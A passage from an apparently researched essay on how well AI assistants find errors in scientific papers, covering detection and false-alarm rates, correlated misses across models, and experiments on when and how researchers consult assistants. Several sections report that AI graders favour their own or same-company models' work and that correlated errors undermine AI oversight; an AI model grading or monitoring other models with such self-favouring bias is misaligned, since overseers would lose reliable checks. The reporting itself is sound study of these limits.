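| Biswas and colleagues | 783 planted, AI research | 64% (the conference's system) | Not counted |
| Litvak | 100 planted, psychology | 71% (GPT-5.5) | Not counted |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Planted, eight fields | 72% (OpenAIReview with GPT-5.5) | Not counted |
| Zubeldia and colleagues | 177 planted, astrophysics | 71% (Skepthical) | 3% of flags |
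| Zubeldia and colleagues | 180 planted, machine learning | 81% (GPT-5.5) | 13% of flags |
| Jayaram and colleagues | 29 real, mathematics and computer science | 90% (Google's tool) | Not counted |

The AI figures look impressive next to those of the BMJ's human reviewers, who found 29% of the major errors in the first paper they read, but the two aren't strictly comparable because the AI systems and the reviewers were given different papers. The models found Litvak's first set of errors so easily that he replaced it with subtler ones, so the errors he used are at least not trivial.

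The highest figure in the table may be somewhat too high. The 29 errors had already led to public corrections or retractions, so the model's training data may have included some of them, and Google's tool can also search the web. But the tool's design clearly helped. It divides a paper into sections and spends more computing power on the difficult ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 55% of the errors when it read each whole paper once. In one case, Gemini accepted a false claim about a class of mathematical spaces on a single reading, while the full tool constructed a counterexample that invalidated the paper's main theorem.

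A user's instructions can matter as much as the choice of model. Zubeldia and colleagues gave Claude Code the astrophysics papers with a one-sentence request for a referee's report, and it found 29% of the errors. With detailed instructions on what to check, the same model with the same tools found 61%. It also wrote 21 programs to test the papers' numbers, after writing none in response to the one-sentence request. A researcher who uploads a draft and asks for comments probably gets a result closer to the 29%.

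### What every system missed

In Litvak's test, all seven errors that no system found were omissions. In each case he had deleted something a reader would need, and the paper still read smoothly. One deletion was the authors' statement that they had reported all their measures and exclusions. Without that statement, a reader can't rule out that they tried many analyses and published only the one that worked, but no system raised this possibility.

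The colleague at lunch prevented this kind of error. If the student's paper never mentioned that the hospital had changed its memory test, nothing in it would look wrong. To notice the omission, a reader would have to know what such a paper should contain, and people who have used similar data often do. The systems found some of the other omissions Litvak planted, so they can notice some gaps. Litvak didn't test human reviewers, who might also have missed all seven.

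The systems also had difficulty finding errors about other people's work. Zubeldia and colleagues altered some sentences so that they misreported what a cited paper had found. In astrophysics, Skepthical caught 47% of these errors, and no other system caught more than 27%. Skepthical has to download and read the cited papers, while Claude Code could have but never did. In machine learning, several systems did just as well without reading the cited papers, apparently because the models had already learned that literature. Assistants may therefore be less able to catch such errors from memory in small fields, where researchers also have fewer colleagues to ask.

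### False alarms

Detection rates mean little without a count of false alarms, and Bianchi and colleagues made the most careful count. Their checker reported at least one mistake in 99% of 2,500 published AI papers. They checked all 316 reported mistakes in 60 of the papers by hand and confirmed 263, or 83%. Most of the confirmed mistakes were small, such as a wrong cross-reference or a typo in a formula, but they judged 86 serious enough to affect a result or mislead a reader.

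The people who confirmed the errors had also built the checker, which may have made them lenient. Still, a wrong formula is fairly easy to recognize once someone points it out. One paper gave the size of a public dataset as 30 million pairs, but the dataset has about 0.3 million.

Weaker models can be much less discriminating. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) reports that the open model Gemma 3 27B flagged "clear errors" in almost every article it read from eight journals. Many of those articles probably did contain some error, as the GPT-5 results suggest. But a warning that comes with almost every paper is useful to an editor only if it names a specific mistake that someone can check.

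Zubeldia and colleagues report low false-alarm rates, but nearly all of these rates are based on judgments by other AI systems. Objections to a paper's mathematics were the least reliable. Among the stronger systems, 30% of these objections were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. A part of Skepthical, one of the systems in the test, judged the mathematical objections. A person checked the judging for only one paper, and only for whether systems had found the planted errors.

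Users' reactions suggest that false alarms are fairly common. When Nguyen and colleagues put OpenAIReview online, about 41% of the votes on its comments were negative, and most complaints were about false alarms and trivial points. Google offered its tool to authors before they submitted papers to two conferences, STOC (theoretical computer science) and ICML (machine learning). Only 56% of the STOC authors who answered a survey, and 65% of the ICML authors, said its comments were mostly or entirely factual.

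More than 90% of both groups nevertheless found the tool helpful. Among the ICML authors, 35% said it had found a gap in their theory that took more than an hour to fix. One author described "an embarrassingly simple bug that evaded us for months". An author can tolerate many false alarms for one such discovery, because he knows the paper well enough to dismiss most of them quickly. A reviewer new to the paper has to work harder to dismiss them.

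### Errors with a quick test and errors without one

In mathematics, a program such as Lean can check whether a proof is valid. Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic, so colleagues don't need to check the steps of a proof it has accepted, whether a person or an AI wrote it. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement means what the mathematician intended, because a valid proof can use the wrong definition.

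Code is a little harder to check. Anyone can run a program and compare its output with the published numbers, and the attack on HAWK was easy to confirm for much the same reason. But a program with a mistake produces the same wrong answer every time. In the experiment by Brodeur and colleagues, 94% of the teams without AI reproduced the published results, although the organizers knew that the papers' code contained errors. Rerunning the student's analysis would confirm her numbers exactly, with some patients still included twice. Somebody has to suspect that error or read the code before there is a quick test for it.

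There is no quick test for a badly chosen measure. In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) examined how well models judge the design of an experiment. They described experiments from leading machine-learning papers, then made a second version of each description with one flaw in the method, typically changing about 2% of the text. Some flawed versions measured something other than what the researchers wanted to know, while others changed two things at once, so nobody could tell which had caused the result. They then asked models to read both versions and choose the sounder one.

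A model got credit for a pair only if it chose correctly whichever version came first, so guessing would score 25%. Claude Opus 5 scored 78% on the 1,858 pairs, while the older Claude Opus 4.6 scored 43%. Some of the remaining errors may come from invalid pairs. People with computer science training checked a sample, and their results suggested that about 14% of the full set were invalid. Ebadian and colleagues had also removed pairs that were easy for several models.

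The models sometimes chose a flawed design because it gave more detail, was open about its weakness or followed common practice. A model that favors common practice would be a poor guide in a field where that practice is wrong.

The test was also easier than real life because the models saw two designs side by side and knew that one was better. The difference between the designs showed them where to look. The student has only her own design, so an assistant would have to notice the problem with her measure without a second design to compare it with.

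The AAAI system had similar difficulty with larger questions. It found 76% of the planted errors that concerned correctness, but only 45% of those that concerned a paper's significance. A stage that specialized in significance found 53% of those errors, but the final review left some of them out. The planted errors were also known in advance, whereas researchers usually can't tell whether a question deserves two years of work until they have done the work.

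Assistants may do better at checking formulas than at judging research plans partly because developers can train a model on millions of problems that a computer can mark, but have no such supply of marked research plans. The results of Ebadian and colleagues show that models are improving at judging research designs too. If the gap persists, though, researchers who rely on assistants will have fewer wrong formulas in their papers but could still choose the wrong measure as often as before.

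### The people who check the assistant

When an assistant reports an error, somebody has to decide whether the assistant is right. This takes much the same skill as finding the error, and some people fear that researchers will lose that skill if they seldom practise it. Some AAAI respondents expected reliance on AI reviews to cause a long-term decline in reviewing ability. Anthropic describes the same worry about programmers as the "paradox of supervision".

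If relying on an assistant makes researchers worse at finding errors, the decline could be hard to notice. Suppose an assistant finds 70% of the errors in a paper, and an experienced colleague finds half of the rest. Together they find 85%. If years of relying on the assistant reduce her share from a half to a fifth, they find 76%, which is still more than the 50% she might once have found alone. But the extra errors that get through are all ones the assistant can't find. If assistants continue to have trouble with omissions, for example, many of those errors could be omissions.

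None of these experiments tests whether that decline happens, because they measured people's work while the assistant was available. The assisted teams in the study by Brodeur and colleagues had ChatGPT for a single day, so their lower count of major errors reflects how they worked that day, not a loss of ability. To detect a loss, researchers would have to let some reviewers use an assistant for months, take it away, and see whether they find fewer planted errors than reviewers who never had one.

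People can also get better at working with an assistant. Assisted teams with more AI experience found their first errors sooner than other assisted teams, but the evidence is weak, and the experienced users may just have been better programmers. Focus group members thought that knowing how to question ChatGPT was becoming a research skill in its own right. It may not replace the older skill of recognizing errors, because someone who is good at getting a list of possible errors from an assistant still has to tell which ones are real.

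Reviewers are also short of time. Jayaram and colleagues count 19,463 submissions to three leading AI conferences in 2022 and 45,354 in 2025, and they estimate nearly 74,000 for 2026. They can't say how much of this growth is due to AI. To handle its own growth in submissions, AAAI recruited more than 28,000 reviewers and committee members for 2026, nearly three times as many as the year before. Biswas and colleagues note that a wider pool of reviewers may be less experienced.

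Nguyen and colleagues describe an earlier model of how peer review could get worse. Overloaded reviewers make less accurate decisions, so acceptance depends more on luck. Researchers with weak papers then have more reason to submit them, which overloads reviewers further. In that model, the only way to stop the decline is to get better at telling strong papers from weak ones. AI reviews might help. GPT-5.5 made an average of 22 comments on papers with poor scores, rejections or few citations, and 16 on highly regarded ones. If someone picked one paper from each group at random, the one with more comments would be the weaker one about 83% of the time.

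AI checks are cheap. Brodeur and colleagues cite an average cost of about $365 for people to reproduce a single study at leading economics journals, while each AI review at AAAI cost less than a dollar. But that price excludes the time people spend reading the review and deciding which parts are right. The scientists in Google's survey reported spending a lot of time checking AI output, and some AAAI respondents complained that the length of the AI reviews made extra work for them. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue that the speed of human and organizational change will limit how fast AI transforms society more than progress in AI's capabilities will. In research, the time people have for checking could be one such limit.

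Running a model repeatedly gives researchers more possible problems to check. In an example from Jayaram and colleagues, a model lists ten possible problems each time it reads a paper, with a 10% chance that the list includes a critical error. Someone who runs it ten times can expect to find about one critical error among about 100 possible problems. Their tool is meant to reduce this work by removing duplicates and checking some claims against the web before anyone sees the report.

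GPT-5.5, the best system in Litvak's test, also made more comments than a reviewer could easily check. It found 71 of the 100 planted errors, but it made 512 comments on the ten papers, or about 51 on each. Many of the other comments may have been right, since the papers presumably had flaws before Litvak added any. At five minutes per comment, a reviewer would need more than four hours to check them all for one paper, and a reviewer who stopped after an hour would have checked only twelve.

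## Whether several checks fail together

A researcher who doesn't trust one check can get several. The student could show her analysis to three colleagues, or ask an assistant to check it three times in separate conversations. Even if the assistant finds more errors in one check than any one colleague does, the three colleagues together may find more than the assistant's three checks, because another check helps only when it catches something the earlier ones missed.

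### The arithmetic of shared misses

Suppose that each of *n* checkers misses an error with probability *m*. If they are independent, the chance that all of them miss it is *m*ⁿ. But checkers often have correlated errors, which means they make the same mistakes more often than chance would produce. A simple way to allow for this is to suppose that with probability *c* the checkers share one outcome, so that they all find the error or all miss it, and that otherwise they act independently. The chance that all of them miss it is then

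*cm* + (1 − *c*)*m*ⁿ

If *c* is 0, this is the formula for independent checkers. If *c* is 1, a hundred checkers are no better than one.

The quantity *c* is also the correlation between any two checkers' misses. If each checker scores 1 for a miss and 0 for a find, each score has variance *m*(1 − *m*). Two checkers both miss with probability *cm* + (1 − *c*)*m*². Subtracting *m*², the probability if they were independent, gives the covariance of their scores, *cm*(1 − *m*). Dividing this by the variance gives *c*. A study that reports the correlation between two checkers' misses therefore provides an estimate of *c*.

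The numbers in this example are invented.

| Who checks | Calculation | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|
| Three independent colleagues who each miss 60% | 0.6³ | 21.6% |
| An assistant that misses 40%, asked once | 0.4 | 40.0% |
| The same assistant asked three times, with *c* = 0.9 | 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.4³ | 36.6% |
| The assistant and two colleagues, all independent | 0.4 × 0.6² | 14.4% |

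The assistant is a better checker than any one of the colleagues, and its 40% miss rate is realistic because Bianchi et al. measured that rate for GPT-5 on planted errors. But about 70% more errors get through if the student replaces all three colleagues with the assistant, while a third fewer get through if she replaces only one.

Substitution can still win if the assistant is good enough or its misses are independent enough.

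| Share of errors the assistant misses | Asking it three times beats the three colleagues if *c* is below |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.24 |
| 40% | 0.45 |
| 30% | 0.69 |
| 20% | Any value |

A new model may change both the miss rate and *c*. Suppose an assistant that misses 30% of errors, with *c* at 0.9, replaces one that misses 40%, with *c* at 0.5. Asking the old assistant three times lets 23.2% of errors through, while asking the new one three times lets 27.3% through.

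### Asking one model again

On questions with a definite answer, one model tends to fail the same way each time. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested small models on rough numerical estimates. The correlation between errors was about 0.9 for two attempts by one model and about 0.6 for two different models. A model's repeated attempts varied almost independently around its average answer, but that average was often wrong, and no number of further attempts would have corrected it. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) found a correlation of 0.80 between one model's repeated answers to hard exam questions, and 0.42 between answers from different models of similar accuracy.

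Looking for errors in a document may be different, because a reviewer mentions only some of the problems it could have. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Two reviews by the same model, in fresh conversations, together found 42.7% of the errors. Song also reports that, of the errors found by at least one of two such reviews, about 52% were found by both. If these figures describe the same reviews, *c* was a little over 0.5. At that value, asking the invented assistant three times would let about 24% of errors through, not much more than the three colleagues would.

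Song's evidence is fairly weak because it comes from one author who could not verify some of the records. Pairing the model with one from another company raised the total to 56.7%, but two reviews by the other company's model did about as well. Song therefore could not tell whether the gain came from adding a different reviewer or a better one.

### Asking a different model

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random choices among the wrong answers would have matched 33% of the time. The 60% figure leaves out how often both models are wrong, so it is not an estimate of *c*, but it matters to a researcher who takes agreement between two assistants as confirmation. People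 might also agree on wrong answers, because some are more tempting than others. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared the models with random guessing, not with people.

Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had made them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend among 130 models. If two models are each right 90% of the time and their errors are unrelated, they will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. Goel and his colleagues counted only agreement beyond this chance level, and it still rose with accuracy. They also checked whether accurate models agreed more because they got only the hard questions wrong, and found that difficulty explained little of the trend. If the trend continues, *m* will fall as *c* rises, as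 in the example of the new model. Both studies used multiple-choice questions and models that are now old.

Groups of checkers can also have the same correlations between pairs but miss different shares of errors. Suppose there are four equally common types of error, and each of three checkers misses two of them. In one group, all three miss the fourth type, and each also misses a different one of the other three. In another group, all three find the fourth type, and each also finds a different one of the other three. In both groups, any two checkers miss a quarter of the errors in common, as independent checkers would, so the correlation is zero. But the first group as a whole misses a quarter of all errors, while the second misses none.

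Chen proves that this can happen with any three or more checkers, and gives evidence that it happens with real models. In one test, all 67 models failed on the same 5.2% of the mathematics problems, while a standard statistical model fitted to the pairs predicted 2.1%. The 5.2% is only 17 problems, so the size of the gap is uncertain. When 79 science questions were multiple choice, at least one model answered each question correctly, perhaps partly because at least one will usually guess correctly. When Chen removed the options, every model failed on the same ten questions. Researchers don't usually give assistants a list of options that includes the right answer.

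Nguyen and colleagues ran a test closer to research, in which six models using the same reviewing software each missed between 28% and 67% of the errors planted in scientific papers. If the misses had been independent, about 0.7% of the errors would have been missed by all six models, but 16.7% were. However, the researchers checked 40 of the planted errors by hand and judged that two were not errors and five were ambiguous. If the same proportion holds for all the planted errors, such cases could account for nearly all of the shared misses, but only if every model missed every one of them.

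### Similar answers and similar blind spots

Different models also give similar answers to requests that have no wrong answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave models 100 open-ended requests, such as one for a metaphor about time, and collected 50 answers per request from each model. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's answers to a request was above 0.8, on a scale where identical answers score 1. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82.

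Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that two answers to the same request will look similar even if their ideas differ. Among pairs of answers that expressed different ideas, 20 to 32% still scored above 0.8 for similarity. The pairs in the original study did so two or three times as often, so some of the repetition is real. When Schaeffer's team tested 15 newer models, about 80% of the metaphors compared time to a river. But neither team collected answers from people, who may also often compare time to a river.

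In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) found little sign that models with similar answers also miss the same errors. They compared 38 models' answers to open-ended requests with their mistakes on ten unrelated tests. Pairs of models whose answers differed most in meaning shared about as many mistakes as pairs whose answers differed least. A better predictor was a measure that uses a compression program to detect patterns that two models' answers have in common, whatever the answers mean. Pairs least alike on this measure had about half as much excess agreement on wrong answers as pairs most alike. The student therefore can't assume that two assistants will catch different errors just because their advice sounds different.

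### When a model checks its own work

If an assistant wrote the student's code, she might ask the same assistant to check it. A model that counted patients twice because it misinterpreted hospital numbers will probably miss the error when it checks the code. Kim, Garg and colleagues observed this effect when they had models mark other models' answers without an answer key. The markers overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company, because they accepted wrong answers that they would also have given. Goel and colleagues found that markers gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after accounting for accuracy.

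A model may also favour its own work for other reasons. According to *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026), Panickssery and colleagues reported in 2024 that models preferred their own summaries to other models'. But a strong model may prefer its own summary because it is better, and many early studies did not separate this from bias. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the preference persists when models mark against a list of criteria, including on programming tasks. The preference was stronger when the model recognized the work as its own.

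Starting a new conversation may not help much. In Song's experiment, a model that reviewed its own work in a new conversation scored only slightly higher than one that continued the old conversation, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

### Colleagues miss the same errors too

Real colleagues are not independent, so the comparison so far has been too favorable to them. They take the same courses, read the same journals and follow the same fashions. If the student's whole department learned to handle missed appointments from one textbook, three colleagues could approve her analysis for the same bad reason.

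Even colleagues with nothing in common would miss some of the same errors, because some errors are hard for everyone to catch. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026), a paper on doctors and AI, traces this point to Eckhardt and Lee's 1985 work on systems that fail together despite having different designs. Suppose half of all errors are easy and half are hard, and each colleague misses 30% of the easy ones and 90% of the hard ones. Each colleague still misses 60% overall, but three of them together let through (0.3³ + 0.9³)/2 = 37.8% of errors, compared with 21.6% if every error were equally hard. Asking the assistant three times would let through slightly fewer than 37.8%.

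Adding the assistant to the colleagues still helps. If it misses 10% of the easy errors and 70% of the hard ones, it misses 40% overall, as before. Together, the assistant and two colleagues miss 28.8%. So if colleagues also tend to miss the same errors, this weakens the case against replacing them with the assistant much more than it weakens the case for adding it to them.

How strongly errors correlate in practice depends on who makes them. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), a study of forecasting, cites typical error correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters and reports an average of 0.77 between models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), people and models tried to tell real images from synthetic ones. For *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), Shi, Christ and colleagues collected judgements on almost 4,000 questions,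 including whether an AI's plan was unsafe and whether a statement was true.

| Task | Two different models | A model and people | Two people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | 0.77 | Not given | 0.1–0.3 |
| Spotting synthetic images | 0.66–0.84 | 0.26–0.34 | Not given |
| Judging AI behaviour and facts | 0.60 | 0.41 | Not given |

People and models therefore failed together less often than models did with each other, but their failures were not independent. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) also reports positive correlations between people's and models' forecasting errors, and instructing the models to reason differently from people did not reliably remove these correlations. If the student's colleagues were correlated at 0.2, which is typical of forecasters, 29.3% of errors would get through according to the simple formula. But forecasters are mostly strangers,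 and the correlation may be higher among people who share an office and a supervisor.

### People and models reading the same papers

The best evidence on research comes from Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*. They took 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals, along with the original human reviews, and had GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro review the same manuscripts. Forty-five scientists then rated the individual criticisms. The team also paired each criticism in one review with each criticism in another. Both criticisms made the same point in 21% of pairs from two AI reviewers, compared with about 3% of pairs from two human reviewers and 5% from a human and an AI.

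These percentages exaggerate the difference because the human reviews contained more criticisms. Human reviewers averaged about nine each, while the AI reviewers were limited to five and averaged about four. Two human reviews therefore give roughly 80 pairs of criticisms to compare, and two AI reviews give fewer than 20. The number of matches is similar, at about three between two human reviews and about four between two AI reviews. The AI reviews still overlap more, since four matches cover nearly everything an AI reviewer wrote and three cover only a third of what a human wrote.

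One AI reviewer made about 27% of the points that a human reviewer had made, close to the 26% that another human made. Three AI reviewers would have covered about 61% between them if they had been independent, but they covered 46%. That gives a *c* of about 0.43 in the formula for shared misses. The three models came from different companies, and one model asked three times would probably have covered less. About a quarter of the AI reviewers' criticisms matched nothing in the human reviews, and the scientists judged 82% of those to be correct.

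Nguyen and colleagues found a similar division of labour. On average, about seven paragraphs of a paper drew comments from both human reviewers and AI systems, nine only from people, and 15 only from AI. People wrote 80% of the comments about a paper's novelty and other general questions. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) reports that AI reviews of the same paper were more alike than human reviews of it. AI reviews of different papers were also unusually alike, so some of the similarity comes from stock phrases.

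Like the BMJ's figures, these counts may understate what the reviewers noticed, and nobody had a full list of the errors in the papers. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) comes a little closer to showing whether checks fail together. It used research papers on microbes and cancer. A human expert found four errors in how the papers presented their results. GPT-5 found one of those and three others that the expert had missed. This suggests that the two tend to miss different errors, but seven errors are too few to estimate a correlation.

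People and models can differ even more in their judgement of research ideas. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) compares a pair of specially trained models with the majority vote of 48 senior experts on 89 pitches for management research. The models and the experts were both wrong on 20 pitches, almost exactly the number expected if their errors were independent, and the correlation between their errors was about 0.03.

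The calculation requires a study that gives people and models the same papers, with a known set of errors, and reports which errors each missed. None of these studies did this. Such a study would be fairly cheap to run because several teams already have papers with planted errors and would only need to recruit human reviewers.

The reviewers would also have to work without an assistant. Shi and colleagues found that unassisted groups of three people were right on about 37% of the questions that a model got wrong. When people first saw three possible answers from the model, with a reason for each, they were right on about 21% of them. Their overall accuracy hardly changed, because they did better on questions the model got right. The comparison was not randomized, but another kind of assistance had a similar effect. If the student's office-mate asks the same assistant about her result before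 he talks to her, she may have only one check when she thinks she has two.

### A field that uses one model

Suppose ten teams use the same flawed method for handling missed appointments. If each team asks a different colleague, and each colleague has a 60% chance of missing the flaw, four teams will find it on average. If they all ask an assistant that misses it 40% of the time, six will. But the chance that no team finds the flaw is 0.6¹⁰, or 0.6%, with independent colleagues, and 36% with the assistant if *c* is 0.9.

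That difference matters because one team that finds the flaw can publish a warning to the other nine. The assistant helps more teams on average, but makes it about 60 times more likely that no team finds the flaw. The gap narrows if some errors are harder to catch than others, because the chance that ten colleagues all miss the flaw then rises to 17%. If eight teams ask the assistant and two ask independent colleagues, the chance that nobody finds the flaw is 13%, compared with 36% when all ten ask the assistant.

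The calculation is different for mistakes that only one team has made. If the student's code counts patients twice, a team in another city won't discover it by checking its own code. The student's team has to find the mistake itself, and six in ten teams do so with the assistant, compared with four in ten with colleagues. One assistant used by a whole field is therefore most dangerous when the mistake is in a shared method or assumption. The assistant may also have suggested that method, in which case it is unlikely to detect a problem when a team asks it to check the result.

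In practice, *c* between teams may be well below 0.9, because they will describe their work differently and upload different data, and one of those descriptions may lead the assistant to the flaw. Correlation also helps the field when the assistant does see the problem. At 0.9, there is a 54% chance that all ten teams find the flaw, which would almost never happen with ten separate colleagues. A later model might also find it for every team, provided they ask again about a method they believe they have already checked.

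## The case that the way of working decides

A third view is that the effect of consulting an assistant on error correction depends on when a researcher asks, how many assistants she asks, what role they play, and whether her colleagues still talk to each other. If so, the same model should help under some arrangements and do harm under others. People on both sides of the argument tend to treat consulting an assistant as one activity with one effect. Several experiments have tested parts of the third view, mostly with online volunteers rather than researchers.

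### Thinking first or asking first

In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) gave 393 people a set of documents about a public decision and asked them to write an essay defending a choice. The documents conflicted, and some were irrelevant or untrustworthy. Participants had 10 or 30 minutes. Some could use an AI assistant throughout, some only in the first third, some only in the last third, and some not at all.

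Among people given 30 minutes, those who began alone wrote better essays and remembered the documents better than those who had the assistant from the start. Having the assistant from the start led to better essays when people had only 10 minutes. The extra time helped those who began alone a great deal but did little for the others. People's ratings of their own critical thinking hardly differed between the groups, so a researcher who asks the assistant too early may not notice any harm.

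Because the people who "began alone" include those who never had an assistant, the experiment is good evidence for thinking first when there is time, but weaker evidence that asking the assistant afterwards adds anything.

In an earlier experiment, *Timing Matters*, Qin, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 60 people for arguments supporting a health claim. Half could use GPT-4 immediately, and half had to write three of their own ideas first. The ideas of people with immediate access were closer to GPT-4's, with a similarity of 0.90 compared with 0.65. Some of that gap was inevitable, because the other group had written at least three ideas before seeing any of GPT-4's. Qin and colleagues also report that people who wrote their own ideas first produced more ideas overall, but with only 30 people in each group this is weak evidence. They also took longer on average (711 seconds compared with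 575), though this difference could be due to chance.

Neither experiment asked anyone to find a mistake. But a student who has read the hospital's documentation closely enough to remember it is better able to notice when an analysis contradicts it.

### More than one assistant

If one assistant draws everyone towards the same ideas, a second might lead some of them to different ones. In *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance*, Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues (2026) had 247 people write two short essays each. Some wrote alone, some used either Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.2, and others used both models in different roles. For an argumentative essay, one model raised counterarguments while the other commented on logic and evidence.

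| | No assistant | One assistant | Two assistants with different roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average similarity of different writers' ideas | 0.735 | 0.748 | 0.737 |
| Essay quality, compared with no assistant (5-point scale) | – | 0.33 higher | 0.23 higher |

Ideas were significantly more alike with one assistant than with none, and about as varied with two as with none. But the direct comparison between two assistants and one fell just short of significance (p = 0.065), and all the differences in similarity are small. The pairs also added a second model and gave each model a special role, and either change alone might have kept ideas varied. On the other hand, the people with one assistant were split between two models, which may have made their ideas more varied than if they had all used the same one.

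More people felt overwhelmed or confused with two assistants than with one, and fewer found the support helpful, so a researcher who tries a second assistant may soon go back to one.

In a mathematics experiment by the same team, 315 people practised problems and then solved similar ones without help. Those who had practised alone got about 42% of answers right, compared with 48% for those who had practised with two simulated classmates, 59% with a simulated tutor, and 65% with both the tutor and the classmates. The tutor clearly helped, but the further gain from adding classmates could easily be due to chance. The researchers had wanted about 600 participants.

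One classmate was designed to make arithmetic slips and the other to misunderstand concepts. Participants rated the first more harshly on almost every quality, perhaps because arithmetic errors are easier to notice than conceptual ones. Researchers may likewise put too much trust in an assistant that calculates correctly but has chosen the wrong measure.

### Ten personas and a few simulated peers

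Researchers can also give one model several personas. Wan and Kalman (2025), in *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation*, adapted Doshi and Hauser's story experiment. They wrote ten personas, each describing an imaginary author with a different background, tastes and way of thinking, and had GPT-4o propose 30 plots as each one. On a scale where identical plots score 100, the average similarity was 82.9 between plots by different personas and 87.4 between plots by the same persona. It was 91.0 when Wan and Kalman ran Doshi and Hauser's original prompt 30 times on GPT-4.

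They then asked 97 people to write stories, some with access to one or five plots drawn at random from the 300. The stories' similarity to the centre of their group was 90.6 for people without plots, 90.1 for those offered one, and 90.2 for those offered five. Wan and Kalman did not find the increase in similarity that Doshi and Hauser had found.

However, the experiment was too small to rule out a modest increase, and it had no group of writers who received ordinary plots. The researchers also distributed the personas themselves. Scientists who each invent a persona might choose similar ones, and if a whole field copied the same ten descriptions, its members would again share their sources of ideas. A persona also doesn't add knowledge, so none of the ten could have told the student about the changed memory test.

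In *LLM-based In-situ Thought Exchanges for Critical Paper Reading*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026) built simulated peers for junior researchers who have nobody to discuss papers with. Over two weeks, 46 students read six papers and answered questions about them. The simulated peers commented from the viewpoint of other disciplines, but only after a student had answered. One group of students had one such agent, another had three, and a third received a fixed reminder to improve their answers instead.

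Before and after the two weeks, all the students read a paper without agents, and four PhD students scored their answers without knowing which test they came from. Scores rose clearly in both groups that used agents, but not in the group that saw only the reminder. So the students who used agents seem to have learned something they could apply without them, at least a few days later. This is somewhat reassuring if you fear that relying on AI will make researchers worse at judging papers, though these agents responded to the students' thinking instead of doing it for them.

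Three agents did not produce significantly better scores than one. Four of the 15 students with three agents found the comments nitpicky, and one complained that they always took the form "Yes, but". Twelve of the 15 never highlighted or commented on the papers, compared with four of the 15 students with one agent. The extra agents may have drawn students' attention away from the papers.

The reminder wasn't specific to what a student had written, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of simulated peers from the benefit of any specific feedback. It also had no human peers for comparison, and nobody planted errors in the papers.

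### An assistant that keeps people talking

An assistant can also help colleagues talk to each other. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues tested this in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), using a hidden profile like the one in Stasser and Titus's experiment. Groups of three used text chat to choose the best of three candidates for a university post. Each member's own information favoured a different candidate.

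Some groups had a facilitator based on GPT-5, which wrote either to the whole group or privately to each member. After each message, the system scored three possible interventions from 0 to 100 for expected helpfulness and sent the best one if it scored above 70.

| Intervention | When the system favoured it | Participants who saw it (private facilitator) | Participants who saw it (shared facilitator) |
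|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of the facts mentioned so far | Several topics were under discussion, or people repeated themselves | 98% | 100% |
| Prompt to a quiet member | One or two people dominated, or someone had given no specific facts | 22% | 59% |
| Devil's advocate message for a rival candidate | The group agreed quickly without objections | 56% | 76% |

Without a facilitator, 15 of 46 groups (33%) chose the best candidate, compared with 26 of 46 (57%) with either kind of facilitator. Groups with the shared facilitator also mentioned more of the six facts about the best candidate that only one member knew (an average of 2.3, compared with 1.7). It is unclear whether groups with private facilitators mentioned more of these facts, but they spent less time repeating what everyone already knew. Since any facilitated group could receive all three interventions, the experiment can't show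 how much each contributed.

A group succeeded only if all three members voted for the best candidate, and facilitated groups were much more likely to vote unanimously. Part of the gain may come from helping people agree. In some groups, the facts that members had seen did not put the best candidate clearly ahead. Six of the 11 facilitated groups of this kind still chose the best candidate, compared with one of the eight unfacilitated ones. The numbers are small, but these groups can't have worked out the answer from the facts they had.

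The facilitator had no information on how the candidates compared, so it could not supply the answer. But the shared version did have the topics of each member's private information, such as teaching or funding. In a real laboratory, nobody knows that the colleague at the end of the table has a fact about memory tests, though a facilitator could still ask whether anyone has used these records before.

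### Speaking up against senior colleagues

Córdova's groups consisted of strangers of equal rank. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) studied groups in which one junior member faced three seniors, in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*. They formed 24 groups of four in Korea and gave the members information that led the junior to prefer a bold option and the seniors a cautious one. Juniors believed that the seniors would decide whether to give them a bonus.

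Each group held one discussion without AI and one with an assistant based on GPT-4o. In one version, the assistant posted its own counterarguments from time to time. In the other, the junior could also send it private messages, which it reworded and posted as its own so that nobody else would know who had raised the objection.

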